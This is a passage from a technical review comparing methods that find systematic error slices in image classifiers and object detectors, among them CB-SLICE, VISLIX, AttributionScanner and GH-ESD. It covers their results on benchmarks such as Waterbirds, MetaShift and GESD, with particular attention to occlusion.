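| CelebA, sequential | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.51 | – |
| CelebA, joint | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | – |
| MetaShift, sequential | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.61 |
| MetaShift, joint | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum, sequential | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.66 |
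| MNIST-Sum, joint | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.67 |

The calculation isn't possible for CelebA, because the published accuracies for women are split by lipstick, not heavy makeup. Of the other methods, GEORGE did well only on MetaShift (0.84 and 0.72 with joint training). Spotlight and k-means never exceeded 0.21 on either score.

On MetaShift with joint training, Domino comes close to CB-SLICE on Precision@10 but has less than half its MGF. The most typical pictures in Domino's slices were nearly all cats outdoors or dogs indoors, but about 60% of each whole slice was something else. An engineer would understand the failure from ten typical pictures, but most of the pictures would be wrong if she used the whole slice to choose training data. As on Waterbirds, the main reason is probably that Domino's slices are much larger than the known groups. Its five slices hold about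 120 pictures each, and each group has only 50. A slice of average size that contained a whole group would have an MGF of 0.42, so Domino's 0.40 is close to the maximum for slices of this size.

The jointly trained model made about 83 errors on MetaShift, and 60 of them were in the two known groups. Because CB-SLICE receives only errors, sorting them by class gives 0.72 without any clustering. The concepts therefore account for the increase from 0.72 to 0.86, not the full improvement over Domino's 0.40. They contribute more on Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum.

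HiBug2's scores on MNIST-Sum are surprisingly low. Konforti and colleagues gave it the true concept labels and let it combine up to three of them. The model misclassifies every picture that fits "1 on the left, 1 on the right, not red" or "2 on the left, 2 on the right", so an exhaustive search over these combinations should find both groups exactly and score 1.00. HiBug2's MGF of 0.56 is about what it would get if it found the pairs of twos but returned all 250 pairs of ones, of which only 25 aren't red. The comparison may therefore understate what a search over concept combinations can do.

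These tests also use the errors of concept bottleneck models, which can differ a lot from an ordinary network's. On waterbirds in front of land, the ordinary network was right 75.0% of the time, the joint model 63.6% and the sequential model 47.7%. Koh and colleagues had found the opposite when they changed the backgrounds between training and testing. In their test, the ordinary network was right 37% of the time and the bottleneck models 50% to 52%. One likely reason for the difference is that Konforti and colleagues made the background a concept. CB-SLICE needs the background concept to name the failure, but including it also lets the label predictor use "lake" as direct evidence of a waterbird.

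### Medium-sized landbirds and misread threes

One of the Waterbirds slices contains landbirds that the model calls waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the pictures annotated as "medium size" show waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% when the background is a lake. This slice is a narrower group within the known error slice, "landbirds on water". The model classifies about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the water can't be the whole explanation for the errors.

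It is less clear that size is a separate cause. A photograph rarely shows how big a bird is, so the encoder has to infer size from other cues, possibly including the water. Most medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and most waterbirds appear over water, so water is good evidence of medium size. The slice may therefore be the known background failure under a more specific name. Pasting the same landbirds onto land would help settle this. If the model no longer predicted "medium size", the background was responsible.

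In MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE found a failure that nobody had planted. In some pairs of threes, the model mistakes the right-hand 3 for a 2 and predicts a sum of 5 instead of 6. The keywords include "2 on the right" and "no 3 on the right", which describe the confusion exactly. Domino's and HiBug2's descriptions can't be this exact because they don't use the model's own predictions of each digit.

However, the keywords don't identify which threes the model misreads. The model gets only 5% to 7% of all pairs of threes wrong, compared with 3% to 4% of all pictures, so "pairs of threes" is hardly an error slice. The misread threes are presumably written in a particular way, and the model has no concept for that. CB-SLICE also can't give an error rate for a slice, because it doesn't use correctly classified pictures.

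In other slices, the model predicts every keyword correctly and still gives the wrong class. For pairs of twos, it recognises both digits but gives a sum of 5. Blond men without a big nose are a less artificial case. They make up about 1.5% of the men, while the corresponding share of women is about 22%, and the label predictor has apparently learned too little from so few examples. Konforti and colleagues motivate CB-SLICE by arguing that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions, and these slices are an exception. They are also among the method's most useful results, because more pictures of the rare combination should help here, while misread threes call for a better concept encoder. A method that only reports "pairs of twos" or "pairs of threes" doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

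### Choosing the number of slices from the loss

Konforti and colleagues plotted CB-SLICE's loss against the number of slices for MNIST-Sum. The curve flattened at about five to ten slices, and Precision@10 and MGF levelled off in the same range. An engineer without ground-truth slices could therefore choose the number of slices by increasing it until the loss stops improving.

The evidence for this rule comes from one artificial dataset with nine concepts and two planted failures. In the main experiments, Konforti and colleagues instead chose the settings with which the auxiliary classifiers predicted the concepts most accurately. With joint training on MNIST-Sum, this gave 15 slices, outside the range suggested by the loss curve. On CelebA, it gave 8 slices with joint training and 16 with sequential training.

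The resulting slices are small. Judging by the published accuracies, the jointly trained models made about 95 errors on Waterbirds, 83 on MetaShift and 123 on MNIST-Sum, or eight to ten per slice on average. A slice's ten most typical members are therefore often the whole slice, which helps explain why CB-SLICE's two scores are so close on these datasets. As with PlaneSpot, a failure that causes only a few errors could still go unnoticed.

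### Hidden parts and unreliable concepts

CB-SLICE can make fine distinctions when the right concepts are available, as they were in all four datasets. The concept lists included the backgrounds, the hair colour, "indoor" and "outdoor", and the colour red. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE needs complete and faithful concept annotations that can also describe the failures, and that it may do worse without them. They didn't test this by removing, say, the "red" concept and running CB-SLICE again.

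Occlusion is usually missing from lists of concepts, and common ways of labelling concepts can erase evidence of it. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy CUB labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including one whose wings are out of view. Konforti and colleagues did the same for Waterbirds.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-level labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed in only about 82% of cases, and in about 84% when the annotator was certain. Reasons for the disagreement include hidden body parts, differences between birds of the same species, and annotator mistakes.

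Training on species-level labels does little to make a model use the part of the image that a concept names. Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from a small patch of the image, so that they could see which patch it used. With species-level labels, only 18% of its body concepts responded most strongly near the right body part, and the model often used the head instead. With labels for each photograph, the figure rose to 46%. If a branch covers the head, a model that relies on the head could get the wing colour wrong, and the slice would be named after the wing even though the wing is visible.

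They also blurred the relevant body part in photographs and ran a concept embedding model, a variant that gives its label predictor a list of numbers for each concept rather than just one score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Grouping by concept scores would probably not bring such errors together, since the scores barely change when the part is blurred. CB-SLICE's models are less exposed to this problem because their label predictor uses only yes-or-no concepts, so the predicted class can't change unless at least one concept does. But the concept that changes may be the wrong one. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports a similar result for masked tails, where even large masks barely changed confident predictions about tail colour and shape. It suggests that models infer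 the tail's colour from other parts, such as the chest, perhaps because the tail is hidden in some training pictures.

Suppose we gave a car classifier concepts for wheels, doors and headlights and tested it on cars behind motorcycles. If annotators mark every car as having wheels, the model's prediction of "no wheels" counts as a mistaken concept. If they mark only what is visible, "no wheels" is correct, and the same error looks like a rare combination of concepts that the label predictor handles badly. Either way, CB-SLICE might group some of the hidden cars by their missing parts, but the slice could also include cars behind buses or cut off by the edge of the picture, and its keywords would not include the motorcycle. Adding a "partly hidden" concept would help, as it does in HiBug2, but someone would have to label it in every training picture.

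### A learned dictionary instead of a fixed list

A sparse autoencoder might avoid the need to write the list of concepts in advance. It is a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal numbers as a much longer list, mostly zeros. Each entry corresponds to a direction in the original network's internal space, and some of these directions match a recognisable concept. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 directions on CLIP and used it to predict whether CLIP would misclassify a picture.

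FailSAE averages the strength of each direction over all the patches of a picture and keeps the 300 strongest. A small network then predicts one of four outcomes: a correct answer, an error on a normal picture, an error on a corrupted picture (such as a blurred one), or an error caused by a deliberate attack. In the last stage of training, Ma and colleagues adjust the dictionary and this network together to make the directions more useful for predicting failures. FailSAE predicted the right outcome for 73.0% of pictures on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, compared with 72.5% for the best earlier method. Its lead was larger in separating errors from correct answers. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 78% for that method.

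Many of the directions have no obvious meaning. Ma and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of the 2,458 strongest directions and found a concept consistent with a single class in 25.5% of them, compared with 18.6% for an autoencoder trained without the failure signal. This test doesn't count directions for properties that many classes share, such as blur.

The active directions also change when CLIP fails. Among the 1,000 directions most often active on correctly classified pictures, 703 were specific to a class. For errors on normal pictures, the number was 586, and more of the directions were ambiguous or related to style. When CLIP failed on corrupted pictures of triumphal arches, a direction for the underside of the arch was no longer active.

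FailSAE makes a prediction for each picture and doesn't group the errors into slices. Ma and colleagues didn't test it on occlusion. Averaging over patches discards where in the picture each direction was active, so a motorcycle in front of a car could give the failure predictor much the same input as a motorcycle beside one.

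## Occlusion and object regions: comparing VISLIX with ConceptSlicer

Occlusion tests how finely a method can slice, because errors involving occlusion are easily grouped into a broader slice such as "motorcycle in the image". Occlusion happens at one place in the image, where one particular object blocks the view of another, and a list of the objects present doesn't record this. In a photograph of ten cars and a motorcycle, the occlusion may involve only one of the cars.

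Occlusion also comes in degrees. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) defines an object's occlusion rate as the hidden share of its full area in the picture. It classes rates below 20% as light, 20% to 40% as medium, and anything higher as heavy. Low rates are the most common in natural photographs, so a yes-or-no "partly hidden" tag will mostly mark objects that are almost fully visible.

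In an invented example, 100 cars have the tag "partly hidden". The detector misses 7 of the 70 lightly hidden cars, 6 of the 20 moderately hidden ones and 8 of the 10 heavily hidden ones, so the miss rate for the whole group is 21%. If the overall miss rate is 10% and an error slice must exceed it by at least 15 points, "partly hidden" doesn't qualify, even though the detector misses 80% of the heavily hidden cars.

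Even an exact occlusion rate doesn't show which part of the object is hidden. A motorcycle in front of a car's headlights and a branch across its roof may cover equal areas of the car, but the detector may rely much more on the headlights than on the roof.

### Occlusion labelled by hand

In *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people label occlusion and other differences in ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. An annotator compared each picture with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked the ways in which it differed, from a list of sixteen. Three of these concern missing parts. "Object blocking" means that another object hides part of the main one, "person blocking" that a person or a hand does, and "partial view" that the edge of the photograph cuts it off.

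Annotators marked object blocking in only 219 pictures, person blocking in 105 and partial view in 1,504. For their error analysis, Idrissi and colleagues kept only the main difference in each picture, which left 80, 60 and 640 pictures. They then divided a model's error rate on each group by its overall error rate. Occlusion was one of the three worst factors for a Vision Transformer (a common type of image classifier) with 84% accuracy. The ratio was about 2, which means an error rate of roughly one third. With 80 pictures of blocked objects in the analysis, that rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

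The same classifier handled partial views well, so a slice called "part of the object is missing" would have hidden the problem. If the error rate is average on the 640 cut-off objects and twice the average on the 80 blocked ones, it is only 1.1 times the average across all 720.

These labels are relative, so an object counts as blocked only if it is more hidden than in the typical pictures. They also don't identify the object in front unless it is a person. Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original class labels are less accurate on the same factors that are hard for models, so some apparent errors on blocked objects may be correct answers for mislabelled pictures.

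### How VISLIX groups detection errors

VISLIX works without such labels. Yan and colleagues designed it for object detectors, partly because tags and concept lists miss cases such as a car behind a tree. It takes the detector's output on a set of validation images, sorted into correct detections, false positives and false negatives.

VISLIX first crops each detection error out of its image, using the detector's box for a false positive and the ground-truth box for a false negative. It also crops a context region twice the size of the box. In one false positive, the detector had labeled a box containing three barrels as a car. The larger region showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar, which probably explains the mistake.

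BLIP-2, a network that links images and text, then computes one embedding for the box and another for the context region. Each is an average over three slightly different crops, so the exact edges matter less. VISLIX joins the two embeddings end to end, which gives it a chance of distinguishing a hidden car from a car near a motorcycle. A motorcycle in front of the car appears in both crops, one beside the car appears mostly in the context crop, and one across the street may appear in neither.

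VISLIX includes more of the surroundings for larger objects. If it doubles the box's width and height, the context region extends 100 pixels to the left and right of a car 200 pixels wide, but only 10 pixels to the left and right of a distant car 20 pixels wide. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that small detections may get too little context, which can make their slices inconsistent.

Next, UMAP reduces each joint embedding to ten numbers, and HDBSCAN clusters the false positives and false negatives, grouping points that lie close together and leaving out isolated points as noise. The user doesn't choose the number of clusters. The number of neighbours that UMAP considers and the minimum number of points that HDBSCAN needs for a dense region control how broad the slices are. VISLIX tries many combinations of these two settings and keeps the one with the best Silhouette score.

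In Yan and colleagues' tests, this gave coarser slices for detectors with more errors. They trained four detectors, each for one kind of object, on PASCAL, a dataset of everyday photographs. The last column is an upper limit because HDBSCAN leaves some errors out.

| Detector | Errors | Slices | Average errors per slice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 229 | 7 | 33 |
| Car | 395 | 13 | 30 |
| Chair | 1,011 | 15 | 67 |
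| Person | 2,874 | 24 | 120 |

A cluster of errors has no error rate until some correct detections join it. For each error in a slice, VISLIX measures the distance to the nearest other error in the slice, and it averages these distances. A correct detection joins if it is closer than this average to any error in the slice. VISLIX then calculates

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false positives)

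recall = correct detections / (correct detections + false negatives)

This rule probably makes slices look worse than they are. Suppose a detector finds 80 cars of some kind and misses 20, and the hits and misses are thoroughly mixed in the embedding. A hit is then about as far from the nearest miss as one miss is from another, so roughly half of the hits are beyond the average distance and are left out of the slice. The slice then has about 40 hits and 20 misses, so its measured recall is about 67% instead of 80%.

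Finally, VISLIX uses two language models to explain each slice. LLaVA answers set questions about the crops, such as what they show and how good the light is. GPT-3.5 receives only these answers, can send LLaVA up to ten more questions, and then writes a short explanation of each error. VISLIX discards the least typical fifth or more of the explanations in a slice and uses another GPT-3.5 prompt to summarise the rest.

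Discarding the less typical cases can make the description narrower than the slice. One group of 23 false positives consisted mostly of buses, with some trucks. In the explanation based on the typical cases, the cause of the errors was buses that look like cars, while in one based on a random selection it was "large vehicles, such as trucks or buses". Yan and colleagues prefer the first because it is more focused, but the second describes the group's contents better.

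### Thirteen slices against nine

Yan and colleagues ran ConceptSlicer, which searches combinations of predefined concepts, on the same car detector. It returned nine slices with an accuracy at least 5% below average. They removed the slices that looked inconsistent and merged those that overlapped heavily, often because the segmentation had given one label to different objects or several labels to the same object. This left three slices, compared with the 13 that VISLIX had returned.

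| Errors | ConceptSlicer, after merging | VISLIX |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | Every picture with a motorcycle | Motorcycles that the detector mistakes for cars, or that hide cars |
| Aircraft and runways | One slice, together with race tracks | A slice of airport scenes |
| Buses | One slice | One slice |
| Cars overlapping in the street | None | One slice |
| Exhibitions and open car hoods | None | Two slices |
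| Small detections | None | One slice |
| Snow | None | A slice, after an expert searched for it |

The motorcycle slices are close to the invented example of a car behind a motorcycle. ConceptSlicer includes any picture with a motorcycle in it, even if the motorcycle has nothing to do with the detector's mistake. VISLIX's slice is narrower in this respect because it uses only the area around each mistake, which excludes most irrelevant motorcycles.

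According to its explanation, the slice contains both motorcycles mistaken for cars and missed cars behind motorcycles, so it is still broader than "motorcycle hides part of the car". The embedding makes this mixture likely because both errors produce crops with a motorcycle in them. VISLIX clusters the two kinds of error together and, unlike Domino, gives the clustering no information about which is which. An engineer needs pictures of motorcycles without cars to fix the false positives, and pictures of half-hidden cars to fix the misses.

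The slice's precision was 0.12, or about one correct detection for every seven false positives. This suggests that a large part of the problem is the detector mistaking motorcycles for cars, but precision doesn't measure how many cars it misses because a motorcycle hides them.

Separating false positives from false negatives would help, though occlusion can cause both for the same object. Suppose a motorcycle covers the middle of a car and the detector draws a box around only the visible left part. If that box covers 40% of the true box, the IoU is 0.4 and the detection fails. The predicted box then counts as a false positive and the car as a false negative.

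The figures of 13 and 3 exaggerate the difference between the systems, since Yan and colleagues edited only ConceptSlicer's list, reducing it from 9 to 3. Five of VISLIX's 13 explanations describe parking lots with partly hidden cars, and someone merging overlapping slices might well combine some of these.

Snow isn't a fair point against ConceptSlicer either. VISLIX returned a slice containing snow banks, but that slice also contained tree branches, rocks and dark or blurry pictures. An expert created the separate snow slice by searching for cars in snowy weather and adjusting the similarity threshold until 5 false positives and 8 false negatives remained. VISLIX gave this slice a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, so it contained only three correct detections. The search covers explanations of errors, which correct detections don't have, so a correctly detected car in snow could enter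 the slice only if its embedding was close to that of an error. The detector's recall on cars in snow could therefore be much higher than 27%. Its overall recall was 78%.

ConceptSlicer's slices have low accuracy by construction. VISLIX looks for places with many errors, but a place may have many errors simply because it contains many cars. Its slice of overlapping cars has the most false negatives of all, but that alone doesn't make it an error slice. The precision and recall figures are meant to show whether it is one, and they depend on the rule that leaves out many of the hits.

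Yan and colleagues compared the two sets of slices without ground-truth slices, by looking at samples from a single detector, the 2015 model Fast R-CNN. They had an interest in the result, although three of them had helped create ConceptSlicer and presumably knew how to use it well. A stronger test would have people label every car that a motorcycle partly hides, then count how many of the missed cars each system puts in one slice.

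The test also provides little evidence about concept-based methods in general. VCR, which counts nearby concepts and overlapping boxes, might separate overlapping cars, and would leave out a motorcycle across the street, as VISLIX does.

### Species or backgrounds

A second comparison gave a less one-sided result. AttributionScanner, which Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, built for image classifiers, also clusters embeddings without any tags. It uses GradCAM, a method that estimates how much each location in a picture contributed to the classifier's answer. The embedding is a weighted sum over all locations,

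F_W = Σ W_ij F_ij

where F_ij describes location (i, j), W_ij is its estimated contribution, and the weights add up to 1. If the locations with water have a total weight of 0.9 and those with the bird 0.1, the embedding mostly describes water. Two pictures are then close together if the classifier relied on similar things in them, even if the birds look different.

AttributionScanner groups these embeddings with k-means and increases the number of clusters until the members of each cluster are similar enough to its centre (a cosine similarity of 0.8 by default). Raising this threshold gives narrower slices. Xuan and colleagues used 46 clusters for the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds.

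Yan and colleagues adapted VISLIX to the same classifier by cropping around each bird, and obtained 28 slices. The classifier labelled 85.7% of the pictures correctly, and the researchers looked more closely at slices with accuracy below 70%. AttributionScanner found seven of these and VISLIX found five. If AttributionScanner's 46 clusters were random groups of 26 pictures, about one would fall below 70%, so most of its seven are probably not due to chance.

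Six of the seven slices contained birds that the classifier had judged by their water backgrounds, and the seventh involved land backgrounds. Each mixed many species. VISLIX's slices more often focused on particular kinds of bird. In one, the classifier mistook gadwalls and mallards away from water for landbirds. In another, it mistook kingfishers near water for waterbirds. A third contained towhees in forests, which the classifier correctly identified as landbirds but the dataset mislabels as waterbirds.

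The two sets of slices hardly overlapped. Someone who reads "kingfishers near water" may collect pictures of kingfishers, although the classifier probably makes the same mistake with other landbirds near water. AttributionScanner's broader slices are a better guide to the cause here, because Waterbirds classifiers are known to rely on the background. But they would not have revealed the wrongly labelled towhees, which are easy to notice only when grouped together.

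VISLIX groups errors by what the object and its surroundings look like, so it may spread one failure mode over several scenes. For the chair detector, it returned separate slices for dining tables, desks, living rooms and cluttered rooms. In each slice's explanation, occlusion is the main reason for missed chairs. Although each slice covers a narrow type of scene, it is too broad to isolate one cause of error, because it also contains objects that the detector mistook for chairs.

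### Six experts and a retrained detector

Yan and colleagues also had six machine learning experts use VISLIX. All worked on driver assistance or self-driving cars, and none had helped develop VISLIX. Three explored the car and person detectors and rated the written explanations for dogs and chairs. The other three did the reverse. Each had a ten-minute tutorial and then half an hour with the tool.

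The experts could often improve on the slices. One removed the trucks from the slice of buses. Another noticed a dense group of pictures of people with horses that the clustering had not returned, and saved it as a new slice with a precision of 0.32. In the airport slice, an expert agreed with the explanation but saw that some of the false positives were real cars that the annotators had not marked. All three experts who explored the chair detector concluded that people sitting on chairs caused most of its failures. This one failure mode appears in many of the detector's 15 slices.

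The experts agreed that the explanation was correct for its slice in 65% of cases, disagreed in 14% and were neutral in the rest. They judged samples of ten false positives and ten false negatives, and had no other system's explanations to compare with. Two of them said the explanations could be superficial and miss the specific reason for the errors.

Yan and colleagues also used the experts' choices to improve the person detector. The experts had saved eight slices, including people on boats, people inside vehicles, infants, and people with horses. Yan and colleagues searched the training set for similar pictures in two ways, by comparing embeddings or by using CLIP to match pictures to the slice's written description. They repeated the selected pictures until there were as many as in the original training set, then trained the detector on them for one more pass.

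| Extra training | Precision | Recall | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 0.799 | 0.754 |
| Original training set | 0.607 | 0.778 | 0.727 |
| Pictures similar to the slices | 0.630 | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| Pictures that match the descriptions | 0.655 | 0.827 | 0.785 |

Both selections raised mean average precision by about three points, but another pass over the original training set lowered it. The gains differed between slices. With pictures chosen by description, precision rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on one slice but only from 0.42 to 0.43 on another.

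The result shows that the slices can guide training, but it is weaker evidence that they need to be narrow. Yan and colleagues did not compare them with an equally large set of random pictures repeated equally often, a comparison other researchers included when they tested MCSD and HiBug2. The slices also came from the same validation pictures on which Yan and colleagues appear to have measured the improvement, so part of the gain may not carry over to new pictures. A CLIP search for a description of people on boats will mostly return boats, whatever the description adds about hidden bodies, so broad groups defined by the scene might have worked just as well.

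### Explanations that always mention occlusion

The written explanations seem to give VISLIX the advantage in identifying occlusion, because they can express relations that a table of concepts leaves out. For example, one explanation is that trucks and luggage carts at an airport hide the cars behind them. However, all 13 explanations for the car detector include occlusion as a reason for missed cars, whether the slice is about airports, motorcycles or showrooms, so occlusion doesn't help to tell the slices apart.

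The prompts may encourage this. When GPT-3.5 has to explain a missed object, its instructions list possible causes, starting with occlusion. VISLIX also has a set question for LLaVA about what, if anything, blocks the view of the object, but includes it only if a predicted box overlaps the true one with an IoU above 0.2. If a car is so well hidden that the detector draws no box near it, LLaVA doesn't get this question, though GPT-3.5 may ask something similar.

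Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations sometimes confuse occlusion with misclassification. According to the explanation for one slice of the dog detector, the detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. Towels and pillows had probably hidden parts of real dogs, and the detector had found only the visible parts. Most of the explanations for single errors in this slice were sound, and mentioned both the partly detected dog and the towel. The mistake arose when GPT-3.5 summarised them. For a slice of tiny false positives from the chair detector, the explanation attributed the errors to fabric, spheres and wigs. Adding the size of the detection to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

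Independent tests suggest that recognising occlusion is generally hard for such models. Liu and colleagues pasted computer-generated objects into real photographs, so that they knew exactly what was hidden, and asked 22 vision-language models about the resulting images. People correctly judged whether a named object was partly hidden 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the best model. Fifteen models scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Judging the degree of occlusion was harder. The best model chose the correct range of occlusion rates from four options 33% of the time, compared with 79% for people and 25% for guessing.

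The 22 models did not include LLaVA, and all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model in VISLIX might do better. The typical mistake also differed, as most of the tested models tended to overlook occlusion, while VISLIX's explanations mention it everywhere. The prompt contributes to this difference, since VISLIX prompts the language model to explain why a detection failed.

Even if VISLIX recognized occlusion better, it would still be limited by explaining only errors. A property it finds in them may be just as common among the cases that the detector gets right, as with the zebras that Plumb and colleagues imagined. Yan and colleagues suggest that future work could also show the language model correct detections for contrast.

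## Testing written hypotheses about single objects: GH-ESD and the GESD benchmark

VISLIX groups a detector's errors first and explains each group afterwards. A third approach starts with the explanation. A person or a program describes a possible failure in words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", then checks which objects fit the description and whether the detector does badly on them. The description can include a relation between two objects, which a row of tags leaves out.

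People can test hypotheses about a model's errors themselves. VISLIX, from Yan and colleagues, lets users test an idea by typing a query. VibE, a tool that Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) built at Apple, has a page where developers form and check hypotheses about what the errors have in common. GH-ESD (Grounded Hypothesis-Driven Error Slice Discovery), also from Apple, writes and checks the hypotheses automatically. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first posted the method as *SliceLens* in December 2025. They later renamed it GH-ESD and compared it with a much stronger rival.

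### Writing the hypotheses

GH-ESD first gives Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, a short description of the task but no pictures. For a bicycle detector, it prompts Gemini for cases where the detector might mistake other objects for bicycles, miss bicycles, or label bicycles as something else. Gemini lists many possible failures, marking some as specific enough to search for, such as "bicycle at night", and others as broad topics, such as "bicycle occlusion".

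A second step uses the data to make the broad topics more specific. For a sample of images, a vision-language model describes a particular object in relation to the topic. A language model then extracts a short answer from each description, merges answers that mean the same thing, and turns the remaining answers into phrases. For example, "bicycle occlusion" becomes "bicycle obscured by a car" and "bicycle obscured by a person".

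The merging largely determines how narrow these hypotheses are, and it depends on a plain-English prompt. The prompt instructs the language model to avoid categories that are too broad or too narrow, but doesn't define either. In the prompt's example, "bike" and "bicycle" become one category while "motorcycle" stays separate. For objects that hide a car, the model might merge scooters, mopeds and motorcycles or keep them apart. An engineer who wants finer hypotheses can't raise a number of clusters, but she can rewrite the prompt or add a sentence of her own.

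### A matching score for each object

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, checks each hypothesis against each object. It receives the whole image and the coordinates of the object's box, and must answer yes or no to whether that region matches the hypothesis. Because the image is not cropped, a motorcycle in front of the car remains in view, however small the car is.

GH-ESD doesn't use the answer itself. Before a language model produces a word, it gives every possible word a raw score z, and GH-ESD converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

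s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the two raw scores are equal, s is 0.5. If the "yes" score is higher by 1, s is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, s is 0.95. A doubtful match therefore gets an intermediate score, whereas a tag must be either present or absent.

On a subset of the benchmark, this score reached a mean average precision of 0.47, compared with 0.23 when the model had to output a number directly and 0.18 when it could also answer "not sure". Zhang and colleagues also tried SigLIP, which compares embeddings of the image and the phrase, much as CLIP does. On NICO++, a set of photographs of animals, plants and transport in different settings, SigLIP had a Precision@10 of 0.51, Qwen 0.69 and GPT-4o 0.71. For 1,000 images, SigLIP took a tenth of a second, Qwen ten seconds and GPT-4o five minutes.

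The score measures how confident Qwen is that the sentence applies, not how much of the object is hidden. A car with a tenth of its side behind a motorcycle can score 0.95 if the overlap is obvious, while a car that is almost completely hidden may score low because Qwen can't recognise it as a car. This is a serious possibility because Liu and colleagues found that vision-language models often fail to notice occlusion. These almost hidden cars are also the ones a detector is most likely to miss.

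### Do errors rise with the score?

GH-ESD tests whether a hypothesis describes a real weakness by measuring how the error rate changes with the matching score. If the detector has trouble with bicycles behind people, it should fail more often on objects that match that hypothesis better. This requires scores for correct detections as well as errors.

In *SliceLens*, the test takes all objects whose score is at least t and fits a straight line to their errors. With eᵢ equal to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct detection, the line's slope is

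b(t) = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(eᵢ − ē) / Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where s̄ and ē are the averages over the same objects. The test repeats this for many values of t and keeps the largest slope:

T = max b(t) over all t

GH-ESD accepts the hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold. A slope of 1 means the error rate rises by 10 percentage points when the score rises by 0.1.

The earlier example of a faulty tagger shows why this may help. Only about 22 of the 71 tagged cars were really behind a motorcycle. Suppose that 26 of the 71 have a matching score above 0.8, including 18 that were tagged correctly, and that the other 45 score between 0.5 and 0.8. If the detector misses 60% of the cars behind a motorcycle and about 9% of the others, it misses about 44% of the high-scoring group and 13% of the lower one. This difference can't be seen in the average over all 71 cars.

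Small groups can still produce a large slope by chance. Suppose only three cars are left above a high t, with scores of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, and the detector misses only the last one. The slope is then 50, because the scores are so close together. The test keeps the largest slope it finds, so it needs a minimum number of objects in each window to avoid accepting slopes like this.

A written hypothesis can be as specific as the engineer likes, but very specific ones often match too few examples to meet such a minimum, as happens with combinations of tags. Zhang and colleagues tested "cars occluded severely by trees" and found too few examples to reach a conclusion. The engineer can test the broader "cars occluded severely" instead.

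The test doesn't favor narrow hypotheses over broad ones. If Qwen gives "car near a motorcycle" its highest scores when the car and motorcycle overlap in the picture, errors will rise with the score, and this broad hypothesis will pass along with the narrower one about overlap. An engineer would have to compare the two hypotheses, for example by checking the error rate for cars that match only the broad one.

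The only evidence that the trend test improves on a plain error-rate threshold comes from Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark. The trend test raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 3.7% on average, and the result depended less on the chosen limit. In the revision, they also tried a version based on rank correlation, which measures only whether errors tend to become more common as the score rises. Its F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope, and it remained stable after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

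### How Apple built the benchmark

GESD, the Grounded Error Slice Dataset, contains real errors made by standard models. It has more than 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a public collection of faces. Zhang and colleagues ran several object detectors and one segmentation model on these images and collected the mistakes. Experts looked for patterns in the mistakes and wrote 42 descriptions of slices, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects belonged to each slice and correcting their boxes or outlines.

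The slices fall into three categories. Some involve confusion between similar things, such as dumpsters and trucks. Others involve an object's surroundings, including other objects that hide it. The rest involve the object's own appearance, such as a blurred face or a closed umbrella. For detection, the smallest slice (missed open suitcases) has 12 errors and the largest (red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs) has 2,449, but both count equally in the average score.

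Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices. Every remaining error therefore belongs to a slice that someone has described, which solves the problem of unknown failures that Plumb and colleagues had with photographs.

This step also makes the failures much easier to find. In the motorcycle example, if "motorcycle hides part of the car" were the only known slice, the step would erase 85 of the 100 misses, and the overall miss rate would fall from 10% to 1.5%. The miss rate for "motorcycle in the image" would fall from 20% to 15%, but that would be ten times the average instead of twice. The narrow slice would still have a miss rate of 60%, which would be 40 times the average. A real detector also makes scattered mistakes that fit no clear pattern, and GESD can't measure how well a method handles them.

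The erased errors may even change which hypotheses seem true. Zhang and colleagues report that "very distant cars" showed no consistent trend and so was not a reliable slice. But none of the 21 detection slices is about distance, so if a detector missed a distant car that was fully visible, GESD would record the car as correctly detected. The hypothesis may have failed the test only because the benchmark leaves out these misses.

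### A lead of 0.42 becomes a lead of 0.10

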